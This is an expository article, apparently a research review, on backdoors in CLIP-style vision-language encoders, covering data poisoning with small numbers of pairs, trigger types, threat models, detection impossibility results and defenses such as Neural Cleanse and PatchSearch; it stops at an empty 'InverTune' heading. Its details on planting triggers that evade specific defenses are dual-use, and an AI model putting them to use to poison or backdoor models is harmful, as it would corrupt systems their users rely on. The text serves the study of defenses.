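# Backdoor defenses for vision-language encoders and the limits of restricted threat models

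## CLIP encoders, backdoors and threat models

A backdoor is behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model so that it appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of a photograph. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing rarely finds the backdoor. Vision-language encoders, which convert images and text into comparable lists of numbers, are easy targets because developers train them on huge collections of captioned web images that no human has reviewed. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021 and which many later image-and-text systems build on.

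Researchers have proposed many defenses for such encoders, but a good number of these work only if the trigger has a particular property: it is small, image augmentation (such as random cropping or recoloring) disturbs it, or it appears only in the image. Such a defense can score very well in tests where the trigger has that property and fail when it doesn't. To judge a defense, we first need to understand how CLIP represents an image and how a trigger changes that representation.

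### Two encoders, one space

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. They map images and captions to vectors with the same number of entries, called embeddings. CLIP scales each embedding to length one and measures how well an image and a caption match by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which then equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

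*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. Each training step compares every image in a batch of N pairs with every caption, which gives N real pairs and N² − N mismatches. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the mismatches. The batch size was 32,768, so each step involved about a billion comparisons.

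Write I_j for the embedding of image j and T_k for the embedding of caption k. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right]$$

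The fraction in the first sum is the probability that the model assigns to image j's own caption among all N captions. The second sum does the same for each caption over the N images, which is why the loss is called "symmetric". The temperature τ is a learned positive number, and a small τ magnifies differences between cosines. If all the cosines were equal, every fraction would be 1/N and the loss would be log N, or about 10.4 for a batch of 32,768. If the model gave every real pair a probability near 1, the loss would be close to zero. No term in the formula depends on whether a caption is true, so the loss trains the model to match an image to a false caption just as it would to a true one.

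A trained CLIP model can classify images without any labeled examples from the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the captions and the image, and picks the class whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

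Suppose a photograph of a dog has the following cosine similarities with three captions. CLIP turns them into probabilities by dividing each by τ, taking exponentials and normalizing. The example uses τ = 0.01, the smallest value that Radford and colleagues allowed.

| Caption | Cosine with the photo | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 88.1% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.25 | 11.9% |
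| a photo of a banana | 0.18 | 0.01% |

The cosines are close together, and a gap of 0.02 is enough to make "dog" seven times as probable as "cat". An attacker therefore only needs to move an image's embedding somewhat closer to the target caption than to the others.

### How a few poisoned pairs plant a trigger

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, in which they get altered examples into the training data. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, built a typical case to test a defense. They randomly chose 1,500 images (0.05%) from Conceptual Captions, a public set of 3 million image-caption pairs, added a trigger to each, and replaced the captions with ones that name a banana. They then trained a CLIP model from scratch on the poisoned dataset.

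The 1,500 images have only the trigger in common, so the trigger is the one feature that predicts the caption. The loss falls when the image encoder maps any image with the trigger to a point near the banana captions. In the dog example, the trigger might change the three cosines to 0.19, 0.18 and 0.31, and the same arithmetic then gives "banana" a probability above 99.99%.

Bansal and colleagues measured the shift directly by adding the trigger to copies of 500 ImageNet photographs and computing the distance between each original's embedding and its copy's. They used 2 − 2 × cosine, which is the squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length one. The average distance was 1.62 in the poisoned model and 0.4 in a clean one, equivalent to cosines of 0.19 and 0.80. The modest shift in the clean model is reasonable, since the trigger in this test was a noise pattern over the whole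 picture. In the poisoned model, a photograph and its triggered copy are nearly as dissimilar as two unrelated photographs. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) reports a cosine of about 0.1 between random pairs of ordinary photographs in a similar model.

Bansal and colleagues found that real photographs of bananas sit in the same region as other clean images, at a distance of 1.5 from the triggered images. This makes sense because the loss compares images with captions and never with other images, so the triggered images can be close to the caption without being close to the banana photographs.

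Carlini and Terzis were the first to plant backdoors in CLIP-style models by poisoning. Their result is now mostly of historical interest, though later papers often repeat it. They added a small checkerboard patch to the images in 300 of 3 million training pairs (0.01%). The model then classified about half of the triggered images as the target class, and the embeddings of triggered images had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.78. Earlier attacks on ordinary classifiers had needed to poison about 1% of the data when they left labels intact.

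Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write that poisoning at a rate of 0.01% gives almost perfect success. The 2021 experiment did not show this, but later results fit the claim. With the same 300 poisoned pairs in the same dataset, Bansal and colleagues got a success rate of 98.1%, and with only 75 pairs they got 95.26%. They used a different patch, smaller batches and about twice as many passes through the data, and it is hard to tell which of these changes raised the success rate.

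The number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their percentage of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number at 300 and varied the dataset size from 50,000 to 3 million, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor stayed strong until the dataset reached about a million. Adding more data within these ranges is therefore unlikely to weaken the backdoor much. Larger models were also easier to backdoor than small ones.

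### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Almost every experiment in this field measures attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy (CA). ASR is the share of triggered inputs from outside the target class that the model classifies as the target. CA is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to lower ASR without losing much CA.

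The definition of ASR excludes the target class's own images because even a model with no backdoor should assign them to that class. If they were counted, a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on a balanced ten-class dataset. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the correction is negligible. Not every paper makes this correction. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, defines ASR as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs.

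CA is hard to interpret without a baseline. The poisoned models of Bansal and colleagues have a CA of about 19%, which is far below 76.2% but normal for a CLIP model trained on only 3 million pairs. The backdoor barely lowered it. Without a defense, the ASR was 99.94% for a patch, 99.45% for a blended pattern and 99.17% for a warp.

ASR also depends on how someone uses the encoder, so a single figure applies only to the use in which it was measured. Instead of writing captions for zero-shot classification, a user can train a small classifier on the image embeddings with clean labeled data. Bansal and colleagues did this using an encoder with the patch backdoor and measured an ASR of 89.81%. Carlini and Terzis saw cases where zero-shot classification was vulnerable but such a classifier was not, and they did not explain why.

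### Kinds of trigger

The oldest kind of trigger is the patch. In *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, a special sticker on a stop sign made a traffic-sign classifier classify it as a speed-limit sign. Carlini and Terzis attacked CLIP with a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about half a percent of the area. A trigger confined to a small region is called a local trigger.

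Global triggers spread over the whole image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack now known as Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the image. In the version that Bansal and colleagues used on CLIP, each pixel is 80% photograph and 20% random noise. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) introduced SIG, which adds a weak sinusoidal signal, a faint wave of brightness across the width of the image.

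*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight, smooth warp of the image as its backdoor trigger, which moves existing pixels without adding content. People asked to pick out the altered images mistook 38.6% of the warped ones for genuine, compared with at most 8.7% for four older kinds of trigger.

An attacker can also compute a trigger instead of drawing one. An optimized patch is a local trigger whose pixels are chosen to move embeddings toward the target as effectively as possible. The main example for CLIP is dual-embedding BadCLIP (Liang et al., 2024), which optimizes the patch against both image and text embeddings. An optimized global perturbation changes the whole image at very low strength. An example is prompt BadCLIP (Bai et al., 2024), which adds learned noise too faint to see and works through learned prompts. Both papers call their attack BadCLIP, which has caused a fair amount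 of confusion.

A trigger can also be a word or phrase in the caption, query or question (a text trigger). Carlini and Terzis attacked the image encoder but confirmed that the text encoder is also vulnerable. A dual-key trigger has an image part and a text part, and works only when both are present. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that answered "wallet" when the image contained a patch and the question contained the word "consider".

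With a concept trigger, the attacker adds nothing to the input. *C^2 ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses concepts that photographs already contain, such as water. Its training data keeps every image unaltered but gives the target label to images in which the chosen concept is strongly present. In the paper's illustration, the backdoored model labels a duck on water as a boat. Defenders have no foreign pattern to find or remove, and a user can set off the backdoor by accident.

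The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) sorts triggers into static patches, semantic changes and associations between image and text. Blended patterns, sinusoidal signals and warps are among the standard test attacks, but they don't clearly fit any of these categories.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals and capabilities and the defender's knowledge and resources. Two papers can both report a backdoor attack on an image model under very different threat models.

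| Work | What the attacker controls | Trigger | Target | Input channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | training, or a model offered for download | patch | a class, or any error | image |
| Chen and colleagues | a few added training examples | blended pattern | one person's identity | image |
| Barni and colleagues | some images of the target class, but no labels | sinusoidal signal | a class | image |
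| Nguyen and Tran | all of training | warp | a class | image |
| Carlini and Terzis | a small number of image-caption pairs | patch | a class | image |
| Walmer and colleagues | training, except for a fixed object detector | patch and word | one answer | image and question |
| Hu and colleagues | all of training | concept | a class | image |

What a defender can do depends most on the attacker's access. An attacker with access to data can add or alter training examples but has no control over what happens afterward. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set, and about 50 examples among some 600,000 still gave an ASR above 90%. Such access is realistic for web data because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the curator of a web-scale dataset usually keeps only a list of links, and the images behind the links can change.

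Some attackers poison training data without changing labels or captions. In the CLIP version of this "clean-label" attack, Bansal and colleagues put the trigger only on images whose captions already mentioned a banana. The attack success rate dropped to 83.58%, but no caption was false, so a check for mismatched image-caption pairs has little to detect.

An attacker with access to training can change the procedure as well as the data, and one with access to the weights can alter a finished model. Gu and colleagues let their attacker do anything, including setting the weights by hand, as long as the model passed the user's accuracy check. This is a practical danger for CLIP because trained copies circulate freely. Bansal and colleagues further trained OpenAI's public model on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. ASR rose from 0% to 94.6%, while CA fell from 59.6% to 58.4%. Someone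 who downloaded that copy would have no training data to inspect and would hardly notice the 1.2-point drop in CA.

The target is often a class, but only because classification is easy to score. An encoder can also feed a system that writes free text, and then the target may be a false description or a failure to answer correctly. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), a backdoor in the image encoder gave the image-reading chatbot LLaVA a 98.7% error rate in visual understanding on triggered inputs, without aiming for any particular wrong answer. Whatever the target, the trigger may be a word, which a defender who inspects only images cannot see.

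A defender's resources can include clean data, access to the training set, access to the weights, computing power, and knowledge of the trigger or target. Huang and colleagues, who specify these in unusual detail, assume a defender who controls training and holds all the data but does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target, or which pairs are poisoned. By contrast, the defender in Bansal and colleagues has a finished model and 100,000 clean pairs for further training, and does not need the original data. Most papers give the defender at least a small set of clean examples, which Abad and colleagues call a standard assumption.

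A defender's resources largely determine when a defense can act. Someone who has downloaded a finished model, for example, cannot use a method that filters training data. Defenses can clean the data before training, change the training itself, examine and repair the model afterwards, or check each input while the model is in use. In the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% of the defenses work after training and 33% during it.

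A restricted threat model covers only some triggers, attack routes or uses. Papers sometimes state the restriction, but more often it is built into the method, and readers have to infer it from what the defense searches for or disturbs. In 2021, Nguyen and Tran examined existing defenses this way and concluded that all of them relied on the assumption that the trigger is an image patch. They based their warping attack on that observation.

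## Why a defense need not work outside its threat model

Nguyen and Tran's observation about patches is one case of a general argument that a defense's success on triggers with some property does not guarantee success on triggers without that property. The argument does not show that the defense will fail on those other triggers. People often confuse these two claims, although they need different evidence.

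### Coverage

For this purpose, an attack consists of a trigger, a target and a way of planting the backdoor. Suppose that someone applies defense D against attack a. Write ASR_D(a) for the attack success rate that remains and L_D(a) for the clean accuracy that the defense costs. Given limits s and c, the coverage of D is the set

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{s,c}(D)=\{a:\ \mathrm{ASR}_D(a)\le s\ \text{ and }\ L_D(a)\le c\}.$$

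For example, if the limits are a 5% attack success rate and a 2-point drop in clean accuracy, a defense that cuts attack success from 99% to 3% but lowers clean accuracy by 6 points does not cover that attack.

A threat model T is also a set of attacks, and D covers T if every attack in T belongs to the coverage. This is a condition on the worst case:

$$\sup_{a\in T}\mathrm{ASR}_D(a)\le s\quad\text{and}\quad\sup_{a\in T}L_D(a)\le c.$$

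Researchers, however, test a defense on n chosen attacks and often report the average attack success rate (ASR), (1/n) Σ ASR_D(a_i). This average can be low even if one attack still works. Even if the defense stops every tested attack, untested attacks in the threat model T may still succeed.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst-case standard for detectors. Under its definition, a detector has error α only if its error stays at or below α for every combination of clean and poisoned data in a stated set.

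### The argument

A defense's threat model can be restricted explicitly, for example to patches only, or implicitly by how the method works. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) identifies four kinds of assumption behind existing defenses and a way each can fail.

| What the defense assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal representations | The attacker designs them to blend in |
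| The trigger has a certain shape or size | The attacker uses another inconspicuous trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data | The attacker leaves the labels correct |
| The model can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison | Real datasets contain rare features that matter for accuracy |

The case against trusting a defense beyond its assumption then has three premises:

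1. A defense acts on some property of the trigger or of the trigger's effects.
2. A model can have a backdoor without that property.
3. The attacker chooses the trigger.

The first two premises are enough to show that a defense that works on triggers with the property is not guaranteed to work on other triggers. The attacker's freedom to choose the trigger is also a reason to expect the defense to fail, because an attacker who knows the defense can pick a trigger it misses.

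Pichler and colleagues give an example with 150 two-dimensional data points, half of them poisoned. The detector projects the points onto a single line and tests whether the result looks like clean data. The attacker, who knows the line, shifts the poisoned points without changing the distribution along it. The test returned a p-value of 0.24, far from significant, although the poisoned points had changed the classifier's decisions.

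Some defenses restrict the attack route instead of the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses verified training, in which a provider must prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The proof does not depend on what the trigger looks like. But it does not help if the agreed data already contain poisoned pairs, and the method suits only a provider who supplies computing power rather than expertise.

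### Triggers as natural features

The second premise would be false if all backdoors shared some distinguishing property. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. A model trained on unmodified ImageNet can behave similarly, classifying a photograph as "tennis ball" once a tennis ball is added to it. A detector that flags every feature with such an effect would therefore flag a lot of clean data.

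These examples are persuasive, but they don't prove impossibility. The hat differs from a natural feature only in that someone put it there on purpose, and the training set contains no information about intent.

There is one thing that every successful backdoor does have, which is a strong effect on the model. Khaddaj and colleagues tried to build a defense on this. Let g(k) be the average score that a model gives to the assigned label on examples with some feature, when k training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature at k is the gain from one more example:

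$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

For a trigger, g(0) is low because a model trained without poisoned examples ignores the trigger. If the training set contains p poisoned examples and the attack works, g(p) is high. The score g must therefore rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. The key assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by a margin δ, than every other feature found in the same number of examples, with strength measured at a fixed fraction of p.

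They proved that if this holds and δ is large enough, a certain optimization problem has exactly one solution, the set of poisoned examples. "Large enough" means

$$\delta>2pC\varepsilon^{1/2}n^{1/4},$$

where n is the size of the training set, C is a constant, and ε is the error of a linear formula that predicts how a model trained on part of the data will behave. The defender would need to know p, and the problem is NP-hard in general, so the working version of the defense uses a greedy search and has no such guarantee.

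In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the defense restored accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in all eight settings and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Each setting required training 100,000 models, which is infeasible for CLIP.

The assumption also failed in one setting, where 5% of the data was poisoned. Even a random half of the training set held so many triggered images that one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was about zero, and the strength scores barely separated poisoned from clean examples (60.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect). Measuring on random 30% subsets raised the score to 99.34, but the researchers had to know to use smaller subsets.

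An attacker can also use a trigger that is weaker than some natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then be the better backdoor, so there is no reason for a defense to remove the planted one instead. That is a fair point about definitions, but the user's model still contains a working backdoor.

### Detection as a statistical test

Pichler and colleagues proved an impossibility result for detectors that must decide whether a training set contains poisoned examples. The detector has access to the whole training set and is given the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than any real defender knows. The result applies equally to a defender who has only the trained model and some clean examples.

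The attack must differ noticeably from clean data. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, and here it must be at least 1 − β. Write K for the number of possible training examples and λ for log(1/2α), which grows as the allowed error α shrinks. A detector with worst-case error α then needs

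$$N\ge\sqrt{\lambda(\beta K-1)+\lambda^2/4}-\lambda/2.$$

When K is large, the right side is close to the square root of λβK. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no finite training set is enough, and the worst-case error is 1/2, the same as a coin flip.

For an error of 10% and β = 0.001, the bound for CIFAR-10 is about 10^3697 training images, while the actual dataset has 50,000. For ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the bound is about 10^181252. Only for tiny tabular datasets is the bound small enough to meet. For Iris, a table of flower measurements, it is about 10 examples. Extra clean data cannot help, since the detector is already given the clean distribution.

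These numbers make the theorem look more relevant to photographs than it is. The worst case ranges over clean distributions as well as attacks, so the combination that defeats a given detector might look nothing like real images. The definition also doesn't require the poisoned data to plant a working backdoor. If poisoned examples never coincide with possible clean ones (β = 0), the bound disappears.

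The theorem rules out a detector that works for all data and all attacks. If the distributions of both the clean and the poisoned data are known, detection becomes an ordinary hypothesis test, which can distinguish them given enough data. Pichler and colleagues therefore conclude that detection requires assumptions about the attacker or the data, and they stress that it can still succeed in specific scenarios.

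### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography to study a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. They proved two kinds of results, each under different assumptions.

In their black-box result, the client can query the model but not inspect its internals. The trigger is a digital signature carried in small changes to the input. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. The result applies to any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This is a problem for trigger inversion, because there is nothing to guide the search. However, a client who inspects the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures, which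 the construction is not designed to hide.

In the white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues, the client has access to everything, including the weights and the training data. The company training the model runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Even so, no efficient method can tell the backdoored model from an honest one. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random, so it does not cover CLIP, where training adjusts weights throughout the network. They left open whether these backdoors survive further training.

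One of the white-box constructions assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. Its backdoor is weaker than it first appeared because, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful misleading inputs than the key provides. The other assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which means roughly that no efficient method can detect when data vary slightly more than usual along a direction that involves only a few coordinates.

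Bogdanov and colleagues extended this work to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. The statistical distributions of backdoored and honest models are then nearly identical, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help a detector. Adding the backdoor's secret pattern changes the input considerably but leaves the output almost unchanged, whereas the attacks on CLIP steer the output to a target.

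Several well-known hardness assumptions were refuted in the fall of 2026. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes one and lists others, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem requires exponential time. None of the backdoor results depends on the refuted hypotheses.

The assumption about one-way functions still stands. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but the black-box result requires only that some secure signature scheme exists, and an attacker could switch to one.

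The lattice assumption also stands. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but the white-box backdoor relies on arbitrary lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack, quantum or classical, on unstructured lattices, and its other findings strengthened their theoretical foundation. Bogdanov and colleagues use a related lattice assumption only to prove that outsiders cannot exploit the backdoor. Their proof that nobody can detect it does not rely on cryptography.

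The assumption that sparse PCA is hard looks the least secure. It rests on the planted clique conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can find a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026), from September, confirms that nobody knows such an algorithm when the group is much smaller than the square root of the network's size. But an important part of the evidence for the conjecture comes from proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, and such proofs can miss algebraic algorithms, the type used in all of that autumn's refutations. If the conjecture were refuted, a newer result, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), would also lose its support, because it makes the same sparse PCA assumption.

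### Limited attackers and protection that carries over

Real attackers cannot use any trigger they like. The white-box constructions require control of the training run, which someone who plants captioned images on the web doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves suspect that data poisoning would usually leave detectable traces, because methods that look for outliers in a model's representations have caught some of it. Attackers who need a trigger to work in the street, or who cannot alter captions, have even fewer options. A defense might therefore work against the attacks a given user is likely to face while missing many other possible ones.

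A defense can also work when the assumption behind it fails. Khaddaj and colleagues compared their defense with several others, including Inverse Self-Paced Learning, which assumes that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data. Attacks with correct labels can violate that assumption. The table shows accuracy on triggered images for four such attacks, where higher is better for the defender.

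| Attack with correct labels | No defense | Inverse Self-Paced Learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% poisoned, adversarial | 75.6% | 85.9% |
| 5% poisoned, adversarial | 41.9% | 86.1% |
| 5% poisoned, non-adversarial | 71.7% | 82.3% |
| 10% poisoned, non-adversarial | 52.1% | 71.3% |

The defense worked almost completely against two of the attacks and partly against the others. Khaddaj and colleagues did not measure how far each attack violated the assumption, so it's hard to say how surprising these results are. They do show that knowing a defense has a loophole is a poor basis for predicting how well it will score.

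In the same experiments, Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers in the model's representations, restored accuracy to about 85% against both adversarial attacks in the table. Against an attack that changed the labels on 1.5% of the data, it reached only 31%, and neither result could have been inferred from the other.

### The case for a restricted threat model

No detector can handle every attack, so a researcher has to choose which ones to address, and it is reasonable to judge the defense against those attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, applied this standard to defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model that has no backdoor. They attacked nine published defenses, each only within the threat model for which its creators had claimed security. Six failed completely and one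 failed partly. Athalye and colleagues note that going outside the threat models would often have been easy, but staying within them proved that the original claims were wrong.

A successful attack with a blended trigger refutes a paper's claim to stop backdoors in general, but not a claim to stop only patch triggers. A paper that leaves this restriction implicit has made the broader claim and should be judged by it.

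A defense can fail even within its stated threat model. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested three well-known detectors on triggers within their stated limits, without tailoring the attacks to the defenses. Each detector failed in some cases. For example, Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch, gives every two-class model an anomaly score of 0.67, below its alarm threshold of 2, so it never flags one as backdoored.

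A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within its threat model can succeed. Goldwasser and colleagues proved such a guarantee for smoothing, in which the user adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's answers. The guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if an attacker built the model.

A simple version shows how the guarantee works. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. Suppose that a trigger changes the image by a total Euclidean distance r. The noisy copies of the original and of the triggered image then follow two overlapping distributions, and the share of copies that receive a given label can change by at most their total variation distance,

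$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If 90% of the noisy copies of a clean photograph come out as "dog", a trigger must shift that share by at least 40 points to take away the majority. This requires r to be at least 1.05σ. With σ = 0.5, no trigger smaller than 0.52 can change the answer. A sharper analysis raises the limit to 0.64.

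Both limits are very small. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels that changes each color value by 0.5 has a size of 13.9. Certifying against it with the simple bound would require a σ of about 13, which is 13 times the whole range from black to white and would leave nothing of the photograph. A global trigger that changes every color value in a 224 by 224 image by just 1/255 has a size of 1.5, also well over the limit. Pichler and colleagues describe certified smoothing defenses as restricted to triggers that are very small in both area and strength. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

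Other certificates assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples but allow any trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues describe a method by Levine and Feizi that trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers. In a simple majority vote, each poisoned example can switch at most one model's vote, which reduces the leading class's margin by at most two.

Bansal and colleagues backdoored a CLIP model with only 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million. To withstand 75 switched votes, the correct class must lead by more than 150 votes, so the defender needs at least 151 models, each trained on fewer than 20,000 pairs. Even CLIP models trained on all 3 million pairs reached a clean accuracy of only about 19%.

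## Defenses that search for a small patch

A defender who has only a finished CLIP model can still search it for a trigger. Trigger inversion uses optimization to find a single change that makes the model assign almost any image to the same class. Most classes require a large change. If a small one is enough for some class, that class may be the target of a backdoor. The defender has to define "small", and that definition affects which triggers the search can find.

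### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is the model for most later methods. It describes a trigger by a pattern t, which is itself an image, and a mask m, which assigns each pixel a number from 0 to 1. The altered version of a photograph x is

$$\tilde{x}=m\odot t+(1-m)\odot x,$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the photograph, and where it is 0, the photograph stays as it was. A value of 0.2 mixes in 20% of the pattern.

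For each class c, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(f(\tilde{x}),c)\big]+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The first term is small when the model f assigns the altered images to class c. The second term is the sum of all the mask values, multiplied by a weight λ. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the reconstructed trigger keeps working on nearly all images.

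The result is one mask size per class. To find an unusually small one, Neural Cleanse scores each class by dividing its mask size's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. It flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. Qiu and colleagues always got a score of 0.67 for two-class models because the median of two sizes lies midway between them. Both sizes are equally far from the median, so the score is 1/1.4826 whatever the sizes are.

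The mask penalty favors triggers that cover few pixels. The table shows how large the penalty would be for reproducing several triggers exactly or almost exactly in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Trigger | Mask required | Mask size |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch, 16 by 16 pixels | 1 on the patch | 256 |
| Faint perturbation of up to 4/255, on a mid-gray image | about 0.03 everywhere | about 1,600 |
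| Blended pattern at 20% | 0.2 everywhere | about 10,000 |
| Warp | none works, because the change depends on the photograph | – |

The search penalizes a blended pattern 39 times as heavily as the patch. But it only has to find something small that has the same effect as the real trigger, and sometimes it does. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on CLIP models adapted to a dataset of everyday objects. For the target of a blended backdoor, it found a mask of size 575, compared with 9,875 in a clean model. The masks for a warp and for the faint perturbation of prompt BadCLIP were much larger, at 4,896 and 3,836.

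Neural Cleanse did badly across ten datasets. It identified the right target in only 4 of 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 140 classes. Its AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, was 0.495, about the same as guessing (0.5). One reason is that it could find a working trigger for almost every class, including those without a backdoor. The test was hard because Neural Cleanse was not designed for CLIP and most of the triggers covered the whole image.

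### PatchSearch

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, state their restriction in the title. Their method, PatchSearch, cleans the training data of image encoders that learn from pictures without labels or captions. The attacker pastes a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the area, onto training photographs of the target category. PatchSearch then works as follows:

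1. It trains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by their embeddings. Poisoned images tend to end up together because they share the trigger.
2. For a given image, it uses Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions with the most influence on a model's output, to find what put the image in its cluster. It cuts out a square of 60 by 60 pixels there.
3. It pastes the square onto 1,000 other images and counts how many of them move to the first image's cluster. This count is the image's poison score.
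4. It scores two images per cluster, drops the least suspicious quarter of the clusters, and repeats. In this way it scores only about 6% of the dataset.
5. It trains a classifier to recognize the 20 highest-scoring squares, removes every image that the classifier flags, and trains a new encoder on the rest.

Tejankar and colleagues tested this on 127,000 photographs in 100 classes, averaging over ten targets. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the filter caught 98.8% of the poisoned ones. About half of the images it removed were clean, but it removed only 1.2% of the dataset. Attack success fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, and clean accuracy fell only from 70.6% to 70.2%. With 1% poisoned, attack success fell from 51.2% to 1.5%. Attack success was 0.5% for an encoder trained on clean data, so the defense removed nearly all of the backdoor.

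PatchSearch also tolerated some variation in the trigger. When five patches covered about a quarter of each poisoned image, it cut the attack success rate from 40% to under 1%, though each patch was still a small square that worked alone. The defender doesn't need to know the patch size either. Of the square sizes that Tejankar and colleagues tried, the one whose poison scores varied most relative to their average also found poisoned images most reliably.

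In one smaller encoder, the backdoor attack succeeded only 14.2% of the time, too rarely for PatchSearch to detect it, so Tejankar and colleagues had to filter the data with a different encoder that was easier to attack.

PatchSearch assumes that the patch is smaller than the objects in the photographs, as its paper acknowledges. A square cut from a blended pattern would contain only about 7% of the trigger, so it would probably move few images to another cluster. The paper does not test this. PatchSearch also requires the training data and at least two training runs.

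### InverTune

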